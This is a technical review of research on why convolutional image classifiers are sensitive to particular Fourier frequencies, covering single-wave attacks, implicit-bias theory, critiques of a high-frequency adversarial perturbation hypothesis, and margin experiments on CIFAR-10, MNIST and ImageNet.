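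The argument starts with a stack of circular convolution layers without nonlinearities. If the input is a wave of frequency k whose strengths in the input channels form a vector aₖ, each layer returns the same wave with different channel strengths. The whole stack therefore returns it with strengths Gₖaₖ, where Gₖ is a small matrix that depends on the filters. Waves of different frequencies stay perpendicular, so the squared length of the output is the sum of ‖Gₖaₖ‖² over all frequencies. Among inputs of a given Euclidean length, a single wave with the right channel strengths therefore produces the largest output. For the averaging filter (1, 1, 0, 0) on four pixels, it is the constant wave.

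This holds for any weights, including random ones. Tsuzuku and Sato extended the result to skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and to normalization layers at test time. The result changes slightly for layers that keep only every s-th pixel in each direction. Some waves become identical when sampled this way, so the most amplified input can be a combination of up to s² waves. The argument does not cover max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

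The proof concerns the output of the convolution layers, but an attacker needs to change the label. In a linear network with a fully connected output layer, the ℓ2 perturbation that changes the decision most points along β, which can be any vector. If a linear network instead averages its last layer over all positions, its decision depends only on the constant wave, however much the layers amplify other waves. The structural argument therefore explains why waves can disturb a network's internal activity, but explaining why they change its decision also requires either the implicit bias, which makes β sparse in frequency, or some effect of the nonlinearities. Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may be poor for deep networks and treat sensitivity to waves as a hypothesis to test.

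Their attack adds the same wave to all three colour channels of every image and clips the result to the valid range. The attacker chooses only the wave's frequency, a pair of whole numbers, by trying candidates on a batch of images and counting how many predicted labels change. This needs no access to the network's weights or confidence scores. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed under random noise and under the best single wave. The pixel-ℓ∞ limit was 10/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 30/255 for the others.

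| Dataset | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 → 0.4 | 55.8 → 90.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5.4 → 12.5 | 11.4 → 48.1 | 8.3 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 56.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.1 → 64.9 | 5.2 → 90.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 4.6 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 → 63.3 | 8.1 → 82.3 | 6.8 → 72.2 | 5.4 → 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 → 83.4 | 26.4 → 93.7 | 25.9 → 95.8 | 22.5 → 72.3 |

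The comparison with noise is reasonably fair because uniform noise within the same limit has about 80% of the wave's Euclidean length, a difference too small to explain the gap. A few entries look odd. The VGG network on SVHN never changed its prediction under either perturbation, as would happen if it gave every image the same label, and the WideResNet on MNIST was already unstable under uniform noise. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute the relative robustness of LeNet and DenseNet to their max-pooling layers.

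The tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used one frequency for all four networks. At a limit of 10/255, this pattern changed 35–50% of predictions, compared with 8–12% for noise and 46–65% for universal perturbations that other researchers had optimized for specific networks. At 20/255, the pattern changed 62–76%.

Replacing the wave with its sign, so that every pixel moves by the full amount, sometimes strengthened the attack. On GoogLeNet at 10/255, the share rose from 34.6% to 44.1%, but on a ResNet at 20/255 it fell from 68.5% to 66.9%. The linear theory predicts an improvement because, if β is a single wave, adding that wave achieves about 79% (π/4) of the largest change possible under a pixel-ℓ∞ limit, while adding its sign achieves all of it.

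Tsuzuku and Sato also changed individual pixels by up to the full range, and almost no predictions changed. Comparing this result with the wave attack is informative on CIFAR-10, where the perturbations have Euclidean lengths of the same order (about 1.5 for the wave and at most 1.7 for the pixel), but not on ImageNet, where a wave at 20/255 is at least 12 times as long as any one-pixel change.

When one wave fooled a network, waves of similar frequency usually did too, so the heat maps of fooling rates contain bright patches instead of isolated points. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to small kernels. They trained a single layer of 3 × 3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one wave on a 32 × 32 image, and it also responded strongly to neighbouring frequencies. This matches the theory that short filters can only strengthen or weaken broad frequency bands. The position of the patches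 differed between datasets and architectures. ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones.

### The fully connected control

Tsuzuku and Sato included a network without convolutions, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On most datasets, its heat map had no comparable sensitive patches, and single waves changed its predictions less often. They take this as support for the structural argument. The result fits the implicit bias theory equally well, because that theory also predicts that a fully connected network withstands single waves better than a convolutional one.

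The fully connected network is a weak control because Tsuzuku and Sato report neither its accuracy nor how often random noise changes its predictions. It may be less sensitive to all kinds of perturbation. Fully connected networks are usually much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than convolutional ones, and a network that has learned less about the images can react less to changes in them. The experiment also tests only the predicted weakness. It does not test whether the convolutional networks gain robustness in Fourier-ℓ∞ in return.

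### Low frequencies and high frequencies

Neither the structural argument nor the implicit bias favours low frequencies over high ones, but band-limited attacks have given different results for the two. To produce example images for a network with standard training, Faghri used a budget of 8/255 for the pixel attack, the full Fourier attack and the high-frequency attack. The low-frequency attack failed at that budget and needed 50/255. Other examples, which also include adversarially trained networks, use 15/255 for high frequencies and 45/255 for low ones.

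These ratios don't directly measure differences in sensitivity, because there are fewer low frequencies than high ones. Even a band that reaches halfway to the highest frequency in both directions contains only 28% of the coefficients, and a band limited to two cycles in each direction contains 25 of the 1,024. At 50/255 per coefficient, the largest perturbation in the two-cycle band has an ℓ2 norm of 0.98 per channel, almost the same as the 1.00 that the full spectrum allows at 8/255. With a limit of four cycles, the band contains 81 coefficients, and the norm is 1.76. Whether the network resists low frequencies better therefore depends on the width of the band.

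By contrast, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2020), cited by Faghri and colleagues, found that classifiers have larger margins at high frequencies than at low ones. The two findings need not conflict, because a limit on each Fourier coefficient allows a larger total perturbation in bands with more coefficients, while a limit on Euclidean length does not.

According to Faghri and colleagues, Yin and colleagues (2019) showed that adversarial training makes networks more robust to perturbations concentrated at high frequencies and less robust to those concentrated at low frequencies. This is another reason not to infer an architecture's bias from adversarially trained models. A defence can also perform well against ordinary attacks despite having lost robustness in a frequency band that they hardly use.

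Some attacks target low frequencies. Guo and colleagues restricted perturbations to them, and Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) combined a Fourier constraint with the usual limit on pixel changes. The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack has no pixel limit, so it corresponds exactly to the norm in the theory. The combined constraint is closer to a practical threat because it also limits how visible the change to any single pixel can be.

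### A comparison that would test the prediction

A good test would train convolutional and fully connected networks on the same images and measure both sides of the predicted trade-off. The networks should have the same depth and nonlinearity and end in a fully connected layer without pooling. Kernel sizes should range from 1 × 1 to full width, because the predicted bias grows with kernel size. Adding a network with local windows but no weight sharing would separate the effects of these two features of convolution.

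Training should use plain gradient descent from small starting weights and stop at the same loss for every network, since both choices affect how far the bias has developed. It should leave out random crops and flips, because even a fully connected network learns about shifts and reflections from them. It should also leave out weight decay and adversarial training, which add their own biases.

The Fourier-ℓ∞ radius divided by the ℓ2 radius is a better measure for comparing networks than the radii alone, because one network may be more robust than another in every norm. For a linear predictor this ratio equals ‖β‖₂/‖β̂‖₁, which is 1 for a predictor with a single Fourier coefficient and falls towards 1/√D as the weight spreads over all frequencies. In the running example, the ratio is 1 for the convolutional network and 0.58 for the fully connected one. In the earlier example with a single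 training input of 100 random numbers, the ratios are about 0.7 and 0.11 respectively.

In a deep network, the input gradient can replace β. Faghri and colleagues proved that if a classifier f is linear in a sufficiently large neighbourhood of an image x with label y, its radius there is y · f(x) divided by the dual norm of the gradient. The ratio is then ‖∇f‖₂ divided by the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's Fourier coefficients, and computing it doesn't require running an attack. Attacks in both norms are still necessary as a check. If a network curves strongly near the data, its gradient can be almost zero at the image but large a short distance away, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

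The experiment also needs a neutral attack, which could be the same procedure in a random orthogonal basis instead of the Fourier basis. For a linear predictor, the corresponding ratio is then about 1.25/√D, almost regardless of β, so convolutional and fully connected networks should barely differ on it. If they differ as much as they do in the Fourier basis, frequency is not the cause.

The prediction would gain support if the Fourier ratio rose with kernel size and exceeded that of the fully connected network, while the radii in ℓ2 and Fourier-ℓ1 fell. It would fail if the fully connected network had the same ratio. An increase in the ratio without a larger Fourier-ℓ∞ radius would be a mixed result, because convolution would have reduced robustness in the other norms without increasing it in Fourier-ℓ∞. Measurements on training images would test the theory, and measurements on new images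 would show whether the effect matters in practice.

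## Small kernels and high-frequency adversarial perturbations in nonlinear networks

The Fourier sparsity theorem describes a single weight vector β, but a network with ReLUs has a different one for each image. If the network has no bias terms, its output is f(x) = ⟨β(x), x⟩, where β(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels.

If f is linear far enough around every training image, the gradient formula of Faghri and colleagues applies at each one, and the robust radius is the smallest value, over all training images, of

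y · f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖∗.

In a linear network the denominator is the same for every image, so the most robust classifier is the one with the smallest norm. In a nonlinear network the gradient varies between images, so an image with a low output can be safe if its gradient is small, and a confidently classified image can be at risk if its gradient is large. To recover a problem with a single norm, Faghri and colleagues had to assume that the gradient norm is constant near the data. Nobody has proved that gradient descent solves the resulting problem. Lyu and Li's theorem on homogeneous networks covers many ReLU networks and shows that gradient descent still leads to a stationary point of the smallest-weights problem, but small weights no longer translate into a known penalty on the gradient.

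The formula also fails if f curves between the image and the decision boundary. For example, passing the output of a linear predictor scaled to margin 1 through a steep saturating function, f(x) = tanh(10⟨β, x⟩), leaves the boundary where it was, so the radius is still 1/‖β‖∗. But f is almost flat at the training point nearest the boundary, so the formula gives a radius about 12 million times too large. This is an extreme case of gradient masking. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the formula is exact as long as the perturbation stays within one linear piece. But in a deep network, a perturbation large enough to change the label usually crosses many pieces.

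### A ReLU network with a Fourier penalty

For one class of ReLU networks, the Fourier penalty survives. Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures*, studied networks of the form

f(x) = Σⱼ w₂ⱼ · max(0, ⟨βⱼ, x⟩),

where each βⱼ is the product of one or more circular convolution layers and a weight vector. Each hidden unit is thus a linear convolutional network followed by a ReLU. They trained with weight decay, an explicit penalty on squared weights, and proved that with enough hidden units the best solution also solves a convex problem. That problem has a separate predictor for each pattern of active and inactive training examples, and it penalizes the sum of the magnitudes of each predictor's Fourier coefficients.

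Ergen and Pilanci limit the norm of the convolution layers' product instead of penalizing each layer, so their penalty is an ℓ1 norm at every depth, unlike the 2/L penalty of gradient descent. The ℓ1 penalty also requires full-width filters. With one-pixel filters, the convolution layers only rescale the image, and the penalty is Euclidean.

The Fourier penalty depends on where the ReLU is placed. In an ordinary two-layer network, the ReLU comes directly after the filters and is followed by average pooling. Ergen and Pilanci found that the penalty for this network is a sum of Euclidean norms, one for each group of filter weights, and does not involve frequency. The Fourier penalty arises when two layers multiply each other frequency by frequency, and a ReLU between them prevents this. Most practical networks have a ReLU after every convolution, so the Fourier penalty result does not imply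 that they have a Fourier bias.

It also describes the best solution, which training may miss. In a test with six random examples of 20 numbers each, only one of five runs of stochastic gradient descent reached the optimum with five filters, while all five runs reached it with 15 filters.

Ergen and Pilanci suggest that their result helps explain a bias of convolutional networks towards textures and low frequencies. Other researchers have used the related penalty for linear networks to explain a bias towards high frequencies. The ℓ1 norm treats low and high frequencies almost equally, so by itself it supports neither explanation.

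### The implicit Fourier regularization hypothesis

Adversarial perturbations of convolutional image classifiers often contain a lot of high-frequency energy. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the architecture. Their "implicit Fourier regularization" hypothesis has three parts:

- Convolution makes the learned weights sparse in frequency, in nonlinear networks as well as linear ones.
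- Short filters shift the weights towards high frequencies.
- The adversarial perturbations then contain the same high frequencies.

The same seven authors later revised the work for a journal as *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), adding datasets and larger models.

The hypothesis concerns what successful perturbations look like and makes no prediction about how large they must be, which is the subject of the theory of robust radii. Faghri and colleagues describe an early version of the preprint as a hypothesis that convolutional networks resist perturbations with a small Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Duality implies the reverse, since a Fourier-sparse predictor is robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations and tends to be vulnerable to Fourier-ℓ1 ones.

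### What the uncertainty principle proves about short filters

The second part of the hypothesis comes with a theorem for linear networks. According to it, concentrating each filter on fewer pixels increases the share of the predictor's energy at high frequencies. The proof starts from a version of the uncertainty principle,

‖w‖ outside S + ‖ŵ‖ outside Ω ≥ C · ‖w‖,

where S is a stretch of neighbouring pixels, Ω is a range of low frequencies, and C is a constant that depends on both. If a filter w has almost no weight outside S, it must have some outside Ω, at the high frequencies.

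The inequality is correct, but it isn't specific to high frequencies. It holds with the same constant when Ω is an equally wide range of high frequencies, and it then implies that a short filter has some weight at low ones. A short filter must therefore spread its energy across the spectrum, which can mean gaining either low or high frequencies. For example, the full-width filter (1, −1, 1, −1) has all its energy at the highest frequency of a four-pixel input, and shortening it to (1, −1, 0, 0) moves half of the energy down to the one-cycle wave.

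The proof then extends from single filters to the whole network. Because β̂ is the product of the filters' transforms, Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that the low-frequency share of β is at most the product of the filters' low-frequency shares. This step is invalid. The inequality they use bounds the low-frequency part of β from above, but bounding its share also requires a lower bound on the total. The averaging filter (1, 1, 0, 0) is a counterexample. Half of its energy is at frequency 0, so two such filters in a row should have at most a quarter there, but they have two thirds. The shorter argument in the preprint's main text has a similar gap, since it only bounds the total energy of β from above, which doesn't determine how that energy is distributed across frequencies.

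The theorem also defines β as the product of the convolution filters and leaves out the output layer, which has as many weights as the image has pixels and can undo whatever the filters do. In addition, the most local filter, a single pixel, has a flat spectrum. If locality caused a high-frequency bias, 1 × 1 filters should show it most strongly, yet a linear network with 1 × 1 filters has the same bias as a fully connected one.

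An accompanying lemma correctly states that shrinking the filters never lowers the penalty for any given predictor, but the kernel-size penalty treats low and high frequencies alike. This leaves only the weaker claim from the linear theory, that short filters suppress the weak frequencies in the data (in photographs, mostly the high ones) less selectively than full-width filters do. On this account, the bias comes from both the filters and the data.

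### A theorem about decoders that points the other way

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation*. They studied decoders, networks that produce an image and whose layers never shrink it. They proved that convolution and zero padding make these networks more likely to weaken the high frequencies of their input, and that small kernels and greater depth strengthen the effect.

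The two claims concern different quantities. Tang and colleagues analysed the features that a network passes forward early in training, when its weights are still close to random, whereas Ortega Caro and colleagues studied the weights at the end of training. The decoder effect also depends partly on the average filter weight. A filter whose weights mostly share a sign averages neighbouring pixels and so acts as a low-pass filter, and Tang and colleagues list a large average weight among the conditions that strengthen the effect.

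Tang and colleagues' proofs do not cover ReLUs, so they compared the predicted feature spectra with measured ones in a ten-layer network with 3 × 3 filters and ReLUs. They regarded a cosine similarity above 0.8 as strong confirmation because the spectra have at least 1,024 entries. But they compared magnitudes, which are never negative, so even two unrelated spectra of random noise have a cosine similarity of about 0.79. They also say that their findings are hard to extend to image classifiers because they did not analyse max-pooling.

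### Spectra of networks trained on CIFAR-10

The stronger part of the case for the hypothesis is experimental. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, each with one or three hidden layers, and with or without ReLUs:

- fully connected networks;
- convolutional networks with full-width filters;
- convolutional networks with short (bounded-width) filters;
- locally connected networks, which have the same small windows as the bounded-width networks but separate weights at every position.

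They attacked every test image, mainly using PGD with a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and compared the Fourier spectra of the perturbations with those of the weights. For ReLU networks, they used the input gradient in place of β.

Compared with the fully connected linear network, full-width convolution made the weights sparser in frequency, as expected, but bounded-width convolution made them less sparse. The last column below is the ratio of the two norms. For a two-class linear classifier, this ratio equals the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius divided by the ℓ2 radius.

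| Linear network | Hidden layers | ‖β̂‖₁ | ‖β̂‖₂ | ‖β̂‖₂ / ‖β̂‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 1 | 2232 | 547 | 0.24 |
| full-width | 1 | 1598 | 545 | 0.34 |
| bounded-width | 1 | 2623 | 501 | 0.19 |
| fully connected | 3 | 2168 | 554 | 0.26 |
| full-width | 3 | 1418 | 523 | 0.37 |
| bounded-width | 3 | 2392 | 499 | 0.21 |

The ratio is about 40% higher with full-width filters than in the fully connected network of the same depth, and about 20% lower with short filters. If these ratios carry over to robustness, full-width filters shift it towards Fourier-ℓ∞, while the short filters used in practice shift it slightly the other way. This estimate is indirect because nobody measured the radii themselves, and because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so decisions depend on differences between predictors.

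The caption of the preprint's table nevertheless states that convolutional models have a smaller ‖β̂‖₁ and that this supports the hypothesis. That is true of the full-width rows only. The caption for the nonlinear networks has the same problem. It credits both kinds of convolution with perturbations of smaller Fourier-ℓ1 norm, but the bounded-width value is the larger one:

| ReLU network | Test accuracy | ‖δ̂‖₁ | ‖δ̂‖₂ / ‖δ̂‖₁ |
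|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 52% | 534 | 0.041 |
| full-width | 52% | 405 | 0.051 |
| locally connected | 54% | 588 | 0.038 |
| bounded-width | 63% | 665 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 627 | 0.036 |

The networks in the first two rows are equally accurate, which makes them good to compare, and their results suggest that full-width convolution concentrates perturbations on fewer frequencies even with ReLUs. The perturbations of the bounded-width network and of ResNet-18, a standard deep convolutional network, are spread over more frequencies than those of the fully connected network. These results therefore give some support to the first part of the hypothesis, Fourier sparsity, for full-width filters but none for short ones.

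The average spectra show more high-frequency energy for short filters, especially with three hidden layers. The locally connected networks show less of it, so the effect depends on weight sharing as well as small windows. Ortega Caro and colleagues also varied the kernel from 3 × 3 to 32 × 32 on greyscale images. The share of the weights' energy outside a fixed low-frequency range fell as the kernel grew, more steeply in the deeper networks. They did not include 1 × 1 kernels, for which the uncertainty argument and the linear theory make opposite predictions.

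### Why these linear networks are outside the theorem

The theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues requires a training set that a linear classifier can fit perfectly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, and the linear networks in these experiments reached a test accuracy of only 35–41%. They almost certainly could not fit the training labels perfectly.

When no linear classifier fits the data, the loss is convex in β and has its minimum at finite weights. All these architectures can express every β, so they share the same best classifier, and their differences should shrink as training continues unless it gets stuck. The differences in the table therefore reflect how training proceeds, and they can depend on the learning rate and on when training stops. The researchers trained each network for at least 40 epochs and kept the epoch with the highest accuracy. They tuned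 the maximum learning rate separately for each architecture, choosing 0.01 for the fully connected networks and 0.002 for the full-width ones. The three-layer full-width network, which had the sparsest weights, was also less accurate (36%) than the other two three-layer networks in the table (41%).

Another difference is that Gunasekar and colleagues analysed networks with one output. They noted that earlier results imply that two-layer fully connected networks with several outputs are instead biased towards a weight matrix with a small nuclear norm. The fully connected baseline in a ten-class task therefore does not simply minimize Euclidean length.

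Training time also affects the perturbations directly. When Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at successive points in its training, the perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency at first, then became smaller and contained higher frequencies. A network can therefore have higher-frequency perturbations just because it has learned more, which complicates any comparison between networks with 52% and 63% accuracy.

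### How closely the perturbations follow the weights

The third part of the hypothesis is that the perturbations inherit the frequencies of the weights. The rank correlation between the two spectra was positive but only moderate in every network, ranging from 0.24 to 0.35 in the linear networks and from 0.28 to 0.50 in those with ReLUs.

The correlation for linear networks is lower than the value near 1 that one might expect. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to attacks needing only a minimal change, which may use just some of the features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in a two-class linear network the smallest ℓ2 perturbation points exactly along β. The pixel-ℓ∞ limit is probably part of the answer, because under it the best attack follows the sign of β at every pixel and ignores its size. For example, if β is proportional to (3, 1, 1, 1), it contains all the frequencies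 of a four-pixel input, but the best attack moves every pixel by the same amount and contains only frequency 0. With ten classes, an attack also follows the difference between two predictors instead of either one.

The link also appears in networks without convolution. Fully connected networks have the highest correlations, 0.35 among the linear networks and 0.50 among those with ReLUs.

### Planted shortcuts

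Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested which frequencies a network can learn to use. They generated a random pattern for each class and added it to the Fourier coefficients of all training and test images of that class. The pattern reveals the label, so a network that detects it can reach high accuracy without recognizing any objects.

In the first version, the pattern covered a random 20% or 10% of the frequencies. The table gives the test accuracy in percent.

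| Network | No pattern | 20% of frequencies | 10% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, linear | 40.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| fully connected, ReLU | 48.5 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
| full-width, linear | 41.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| full-width, ReLU | 52.4 | 79.5 | 87.2 |
| bounded-width, linear | 41.8 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| bounded-width, ReLU | 56.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |

The researchers concluded that both kinds of convolutional network favour sparse frequency patterns, with or without ReLUs. Their own measurements for short filters don't fit this conclusion well, since the bounded-width networks had the least sparse weights but used the pattern best. A simpler explanation is that the pattern is equally strong at all frequencies while photographs are weak at high ones, so the pattern stands out most there. Any network that emphasises high frequencies will then learn it, whether or not its weights are sparse.

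The full-width networks provide better evidence of a preference for sparsity. Going from 20% to 10% of the frequencies removes about half of the pattern's energy and lowers the accuracy of the fully connected and bounded-width networks, but it raises the accuracy of the full-width networks by 8 to 9 points, several times the variation between runs. The weaker but sparser signal helps only the full-width networks, as the theory would suggest, and it helps them with or without ReLUs.

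In the second version, the pattern occupied a ring of low, medium or high frequencies, and all networks were linear. Without a pattern, the convolutional and locally connected networks reached 40–43%.

| Linear network | Hidden layers | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 1 | 99.8 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| fully connected | 3 | 100 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| full-width | 1 | 100 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
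| full-width | 3 | 100 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| locally connected | 1 | 100 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| locally connected | 3 | 100 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| bounded-width | 1 | 100 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| bounded-width | 3 | 100 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

The bounded-width network with three hidden layers reached 98.5% accuracy with the high-frequency pattern, so a linear classifier with that accuracy exists. All the other networks can express the same classifier but did not learn it. The architecture therefore affected what the networks learned in the available time.

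Depth matters as much as kernel size, since the short filters add only about 12 points with one hidden layer. This is plausibly because the effects of stacked filters multiply. The filter (1, −1) passes the highest-frequency wave 2.6 times as strongly as a wave with eight pixels per cycle, and three such filters in a row raise that ratio to 18.

The table does not show a preference for high frequencies over medium ones. The researchers set the strength of the pattern separately for each ring, at 0.5 for low, 0.05 for medium and 0.0005 for high frequencies, to compensate for the different strength of the images there, so results in different columns are not comparable. Short filters do best in both the medium and the high ring, but this also fits the weaker claim that they discard weak frequencies less readily than full-width filters do. Pinson and colleagues had found that full-width linear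 networks rely on the dominant frequencies of the data, and the full-width networks here ignored the weak patterns. But the fully connected networks, which have no such bias, did little better.

### Digits and other datasets

The spectra showed the same differences between architectures on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The differences disappeared on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the digits' lack of useful high-frequency information, and conclude that the dataset and the architecture together shape the spectra.

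This exception counts against the uncertainty argument, which does not depend on the data and so should apply to digits too. It fits the linear theory for short filters, in which a two-pixel filter becomes low-pass or high-pass depending on how neighbouring pixels in the training data correlate.

### Vision transformers with and without a shared first layer

Vision transformers split an image into square patches, map each patch linearly to a vector, and use attention to exchange information between patches. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at the same accuracy, about 80%. The perturbations of all three transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those of the ResNet, though smaller patches led to higher frequencies.

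The transformer's first linear map is the same for all patches, so it is a convolution that moves in steps of one patch. Replacing it with a separate map for each patch shifted the perturbations to lower frequencies at every patch size. The comparison for 4 × 4 patches is the cleanest in the study because accuracy barely changed (80.1% before and 80.2% after). For the other two sizes, accuracy fell by about 4 points, so a poorer fit could account for some of the shift. The modified network still shares weights across patches in its later layers.

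### Attacks succeeded on every architecture

The pixel-ℓ∞ attack fooled every network, including the transformers and those whose perturbations contained the fewest high frequencies, on 99.7–100% of the images. Changing the architecture altered the form of the perturbations but did not remove the vulnerability.

The test also cannot rank the architectures by robustness, because a budget of 8/255 with 1,000 steps is enough to fool any undefended network. Comparing the sizes of the smallest successful perturbations would have been informative. The study included attacks designed to find these perturbations, but compared only their spectra.

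### Changes in the journal version

Caro and colleagues replaced the visual comparison of spectra with a measurement of the frequency below which half of the energy lies, and extended the experiments to five datasets. Networks with short filters had a higher half-energy frequency than full-width ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but MNIST and Fashion-MNIST again behaved differently. They nevertheless write in the abstract that convolution leads to higher-frequency attacks "independently of the training dataset". They also tested pretrained ImageNet models, and the purely convolutional ones had the highest-frequency perturbations.

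The theorem now refers to kernel size directly, but β still leaves out the output layer, and the explanation still relies on the uncertainty principle. The journal abstract omits the caveat in the preprint's abstract that larger kernels and transformers do not reduce overall susceptibility to attacks.

The journal article keeps the table of frequency rings and adds accuracies without a pattern, which makes the gains easier to judge. But it drops the fully connected rows, which were the evidence that full-width networks used the medium and high rings no better than networks without convolution. The text gives the average gain of the locally connected networks in the medium and high rings as about 13 points, but the table's numbers give 6.7. The article also omits the table of randomly placed patterns, the only one of the two tables that included networks with ReLUs. The conclusion that planted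 patterns confirm the bias in nonlinear networks therefore depends on results that appear only in the preprint.

### Larger kernels in face classifiers

The closest thing to a replication is *Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs* (2023), which shares two authors with the original study. Liang, Ortega Caro and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks to classify gender from photographs of faces. They varied only the kernel size of the first layer, from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11, and trained three networks for each size. They attacked the networks with a method that searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation, so the perturbation's length measures robustness.

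Larger kernels shifted the perturbations to lower frequencies, which supports the link between short filters and high-frequency perturbations in a deep nonlinear network. Changing the kernels in all layers gave similar results, as did two other architectures. The study covers a single task, and Liang and colleagues caution against generalizing about kernel size.

The perturbations also needed a larger norm to fool networks with larger kernels. The linear theory does not predict this, because in that theory the one-pixel filter has the best possible ℓ2 radius, and in the running example the radius falls steadily as the filter grows. The Fourier bias of linear networks therefore probably does not explain why the networks with larger kernels were more robust.

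A second test gave less support to the idea that small kernels make a network depend on high frequencies. Liang and colleagues multiplied the Fourier coefficients in a narrow ring by 16 and measured the loss of accuracy. All networks lost the most accuracy at low to middle frequencies, and kernel size mattered least in the highest of the four bands they analysed, where it should have mattered most if the idea were right. The test is not decisive, however, because multiplying coefficients that are already small adds little energy.

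Liang and colleagues suggest that networks with larger kernels are harder to fool because they rely more on low frequencies. Their comparison of demographic groups does not fit this explanation, because there lower frequencies went with less robustness. Perturbations of photographs of Black people consistently contained less high-frequency energy than those of other groups, but they were also smaller, so these photographs were easier to attack.

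## Architecture or data: what sets the frequencies a trained network is sensitive to

Ortega Caro and colleagues attributed high-frequency adversarial perturbations to short filters, but the effect disappeared on MNIST, so the data must matter too. A trained network could be more sensitive to some frequencies because its architecture makes them easier to use, because they carry more information about the labels in its dataset, or because of an interaction between the two.

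For a linear classifier the profile has an exact form. If an attacker may use only certain frequencies, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that moves an input x to the boundary has length

y⟨β, x⟩ / (the Euclidean length of β̂ at those frequencies).

A small margin in a frequency band therefore means that the classifier puts a lot of weight there. On the running example, x = (3, 1, 1, 1), the margins are:

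| Network | Constant wave | One cycle | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional | 3 | unlimited | unlimited |
| fully connected | 4 | 8.5 | 12 |

Both networks are most sensitive to the constant wave, where the input is strongest. Flipping the signs of the second and fourth pixels makes the input strongest at the alternating wave, and both rows reverse. In these two networks, the data determine which frequency the network is most sensitive to, and the architecture determines how sharply the sensitivity concentrates there.

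### Margins are small where the data are informative

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured such margins in deep networks in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020). They first trained a fully connected network on 100-dimensional noise in which the two classes differed only along one random direction. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it. The distance was 28 in a random subspace that overlapped slightly with the informative direction, so a badly chosen basis can hide much of the difference in margins.

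The image experiments used the discrete cosine transform, a real-valued relative of the DFT. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, but on CIFAR-10 the margins were much more even. The larger high-frequency margins that Faghri and colleagues cite from this work therefore depend on the dataset.

The researchers then exchanged the low and high frequencies of every image and trained the networks again. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. They concluded that the data cause the margins and that the experiment rules out the architecture as an alternative explanation. The second conclusion is too strong, because the new profile was not an exact mirror image of the old one. A fully connected network would give a mirror image, apart from random variation, because rotating its inputs doesn't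 change how it trains. The asymmetry therefore probably comes from the architecture.

In another experiment, the CIFAR-10 training images kept only the lowest quarter of their cosine coefficients. Margins at high frequencies became very large, both in a network trained from scratch on these filtered images and in one trained on ordinary images and then on filtered ones for a few more epochs. The network trained from scratch still reached about 90% accuracy on unfiltered test images, roughly 3 points below normal, but a network trained only on ordinary images scored just 27% on filtered ones. High frequencies thus added little to the accuracy a network could reach on CIFAR-10, yet a network trained with them came to depend on them heavily.

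### How much high frequencies help accuracy

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a reason for this dependence in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Within a dataset, faint high-frequency patterns correlate with the labels. A network that uses them classifies more test images correctly but becomes vulnerable to changes that people hardly notice. They showed eight CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high frequencies alone and wrongly from the low frequencies alone. These examples were selected, so they don't indicate how common such images are.

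Wang and colleagues also split the spectrum at a certain distance from frequency zero, called the radius, trained networks on one part, and tested them on ordinary images.

| Radius | Trained on frequencies inside | Trained on frequencies outside |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

They read the table as evidence that low frequencies generalize much better. The test is unfair to the networks in the right-hand column, because they were not trained on the low frequencies that dominate an ordinary image. Accuracy near the 10% expected from guessing therefore does not show that high frequencies lack information about the labels. Testing the same networks on high-frequency images would have been more informative.

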